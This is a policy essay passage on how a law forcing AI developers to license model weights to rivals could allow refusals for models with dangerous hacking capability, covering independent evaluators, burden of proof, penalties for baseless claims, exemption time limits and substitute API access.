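These cases suggest several rules, which are easier to judge with an example. Suppose a law requires leading developers to license their weights to any rival that asks. A company that sells programming software asks for the weights of a new model that, like Mythos 5 in June 2026, is much better at hacking than any open-weight model. The developer refuses because criminals could get the model through one theft or one careless licensee.

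The law should first list the capabilities that can justify a refusal. "Security" is too broad, like the first draft of the Microsoft clause. A better category would be the ability to take over a defended network without human help. The developer in the example could then withhold the weights but would still have to supply API access, technical documentation and its less capable models.

A narrow category works less well for hacking than for biology, because hacking skill is hard to separate from programming skill. Almost every good programming model might soon fall into the category. A developer might even leave dangerous skills in a model on purpose if this excused it from sharing the model.

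Someone other than the developer therefore has to measure the danger. The Microsoft judgment kept anyone who had worked for the company or a competitor in the past year off its technical committee, unless both sides agreed, and an AI evaluator needs the same independence. It should test the model with the safeguards off, because a licensee or a thief could remove them. Computing costs would be small, since one run through the hardest network that Britain's AISI uses cost $168. Some tests must stay secret so that developers can't train for them, but the evaluator can publish the result and name the open model it used for comparison. If the whole test were classified, like the one in Executive Order 14409, a rival that was refused access couldn't tell whether the threshold had moved.

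In the example, the evaluator finds that the model can take over networks that no open model can, and it confirms the refusal. It shouldn't also decide what the developer owes its rival, because that is a question about competition, and people who test hacking skill have no special knowledge of it.

The developer should bear the burden of proof, as it does under the DMA, because it already has the test records. It should have to show marginal risk, so a general warning that AI can help hackers would not be enough. The judge in the Google case resolved remaining doubts against the monopolist, which is reasonable when a mistake costs money. But a mistaken release of weights is permanent, so the weights should stay closed until the evaluator has finished, which should ideally take no more than four weeks.

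A developer could exploit that pause by making weak claims. If keeping a rival out is worth $20 million a month, a baseless claim that lasts one month earns the developer $20 million, so it should have to pay at least that much when the claim fails. If the evaluator catches only half of the baseless claims, the penalty would have to be at least $40 million to remove the profit. Developers should pay nothing for an honest claim that narrowly fails, or they might release dangerous models to avoid the penalty.

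An exemption also needs an end date, because the marginal risk of releasing a model falls as other models catch up. Suppose the evaluator confirms the refusal on 1 July 2026 and the exemption lasts six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, and in December AISI found that it hacked about as well as Mythos 5. The rival could then ask the evaluator to repeat its tests and end the exemption a few weeks early. If the open model matched the closed one, withholding the weights any longer would protect the developer much more than the public.

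If no open model had caught up, the developer could reapply with new test results, and might succeed every six months for years. A time limit requires someone to recheck the danger, but it can't prevent a long exemption for a model that stays uniquely dangerous. Rivals would also most need help during that period to keep the developer's lead from becoming permanent.

The developer should also be held to what it says about the danger. If it tells the evaluator that no outside company can hold the weights safely, it shouldn't be allowed to share them with a favoured business partner. It should have to protect its own copy to the standard it demands of others, and let the evaluator inspect how its staff use the model. It could still sell access to the model through a filtered API, because filters can make an otherwise dangerous model safe.

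This rule would also discourage companies from contradicting themselves. Anthropic argued in June that other public models could find the flaws that worried the government. If it had already claimed an exemption because Fable 5 was uniquely good at finding such flaws, a regulator could have cited the June statement as evidence against that claim. The regulator would have to check that both statements concerned flaws of similar difficulty, since those discussed in June were simple and a model may be dangerous because of much harder attacks.

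Binding developers to their claims could discourage them from looking for dangers. Safety testing and reporting should therefore be compulsory whether or not a firm wants an exemption, and the evaluator should be able to withhold a dangerous model even if its developer is willing to share it.

Finally, a developer that refuses one kind of sharing should have to offer another. The rival in the example could get API access to the model on the day of the refusal, at a regulated price and with a fine-tuning service for ordinary programming. Security companies could use one of the vetted-access programmes that developers already run. The Microsoft and Apple rules did not require a substitute, so a rival got no access when a refusal succeeded.

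A substitute requirement also makes it less profitable to exaggerate the danger. Suppose licensing the weights would cost the developer $500 million a year in lost profit. If an exemption freed it from all sharing, a false claim of danger would be worth $500 million a year. If the developer still had to provide access at a cost of $400 million a year, the same claim would be worth only $100 million, and the evaluator would face much less pressure.

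The rival could sell a competing product on these terms, but it could not build its next model from the weights. The competition authority could also order the developer to provide computing power, which would help the rival train its own model without giving it the hacking skill. A rival without enough data and engineers would still fall behind, so even a well-drafted exemption harms competition.
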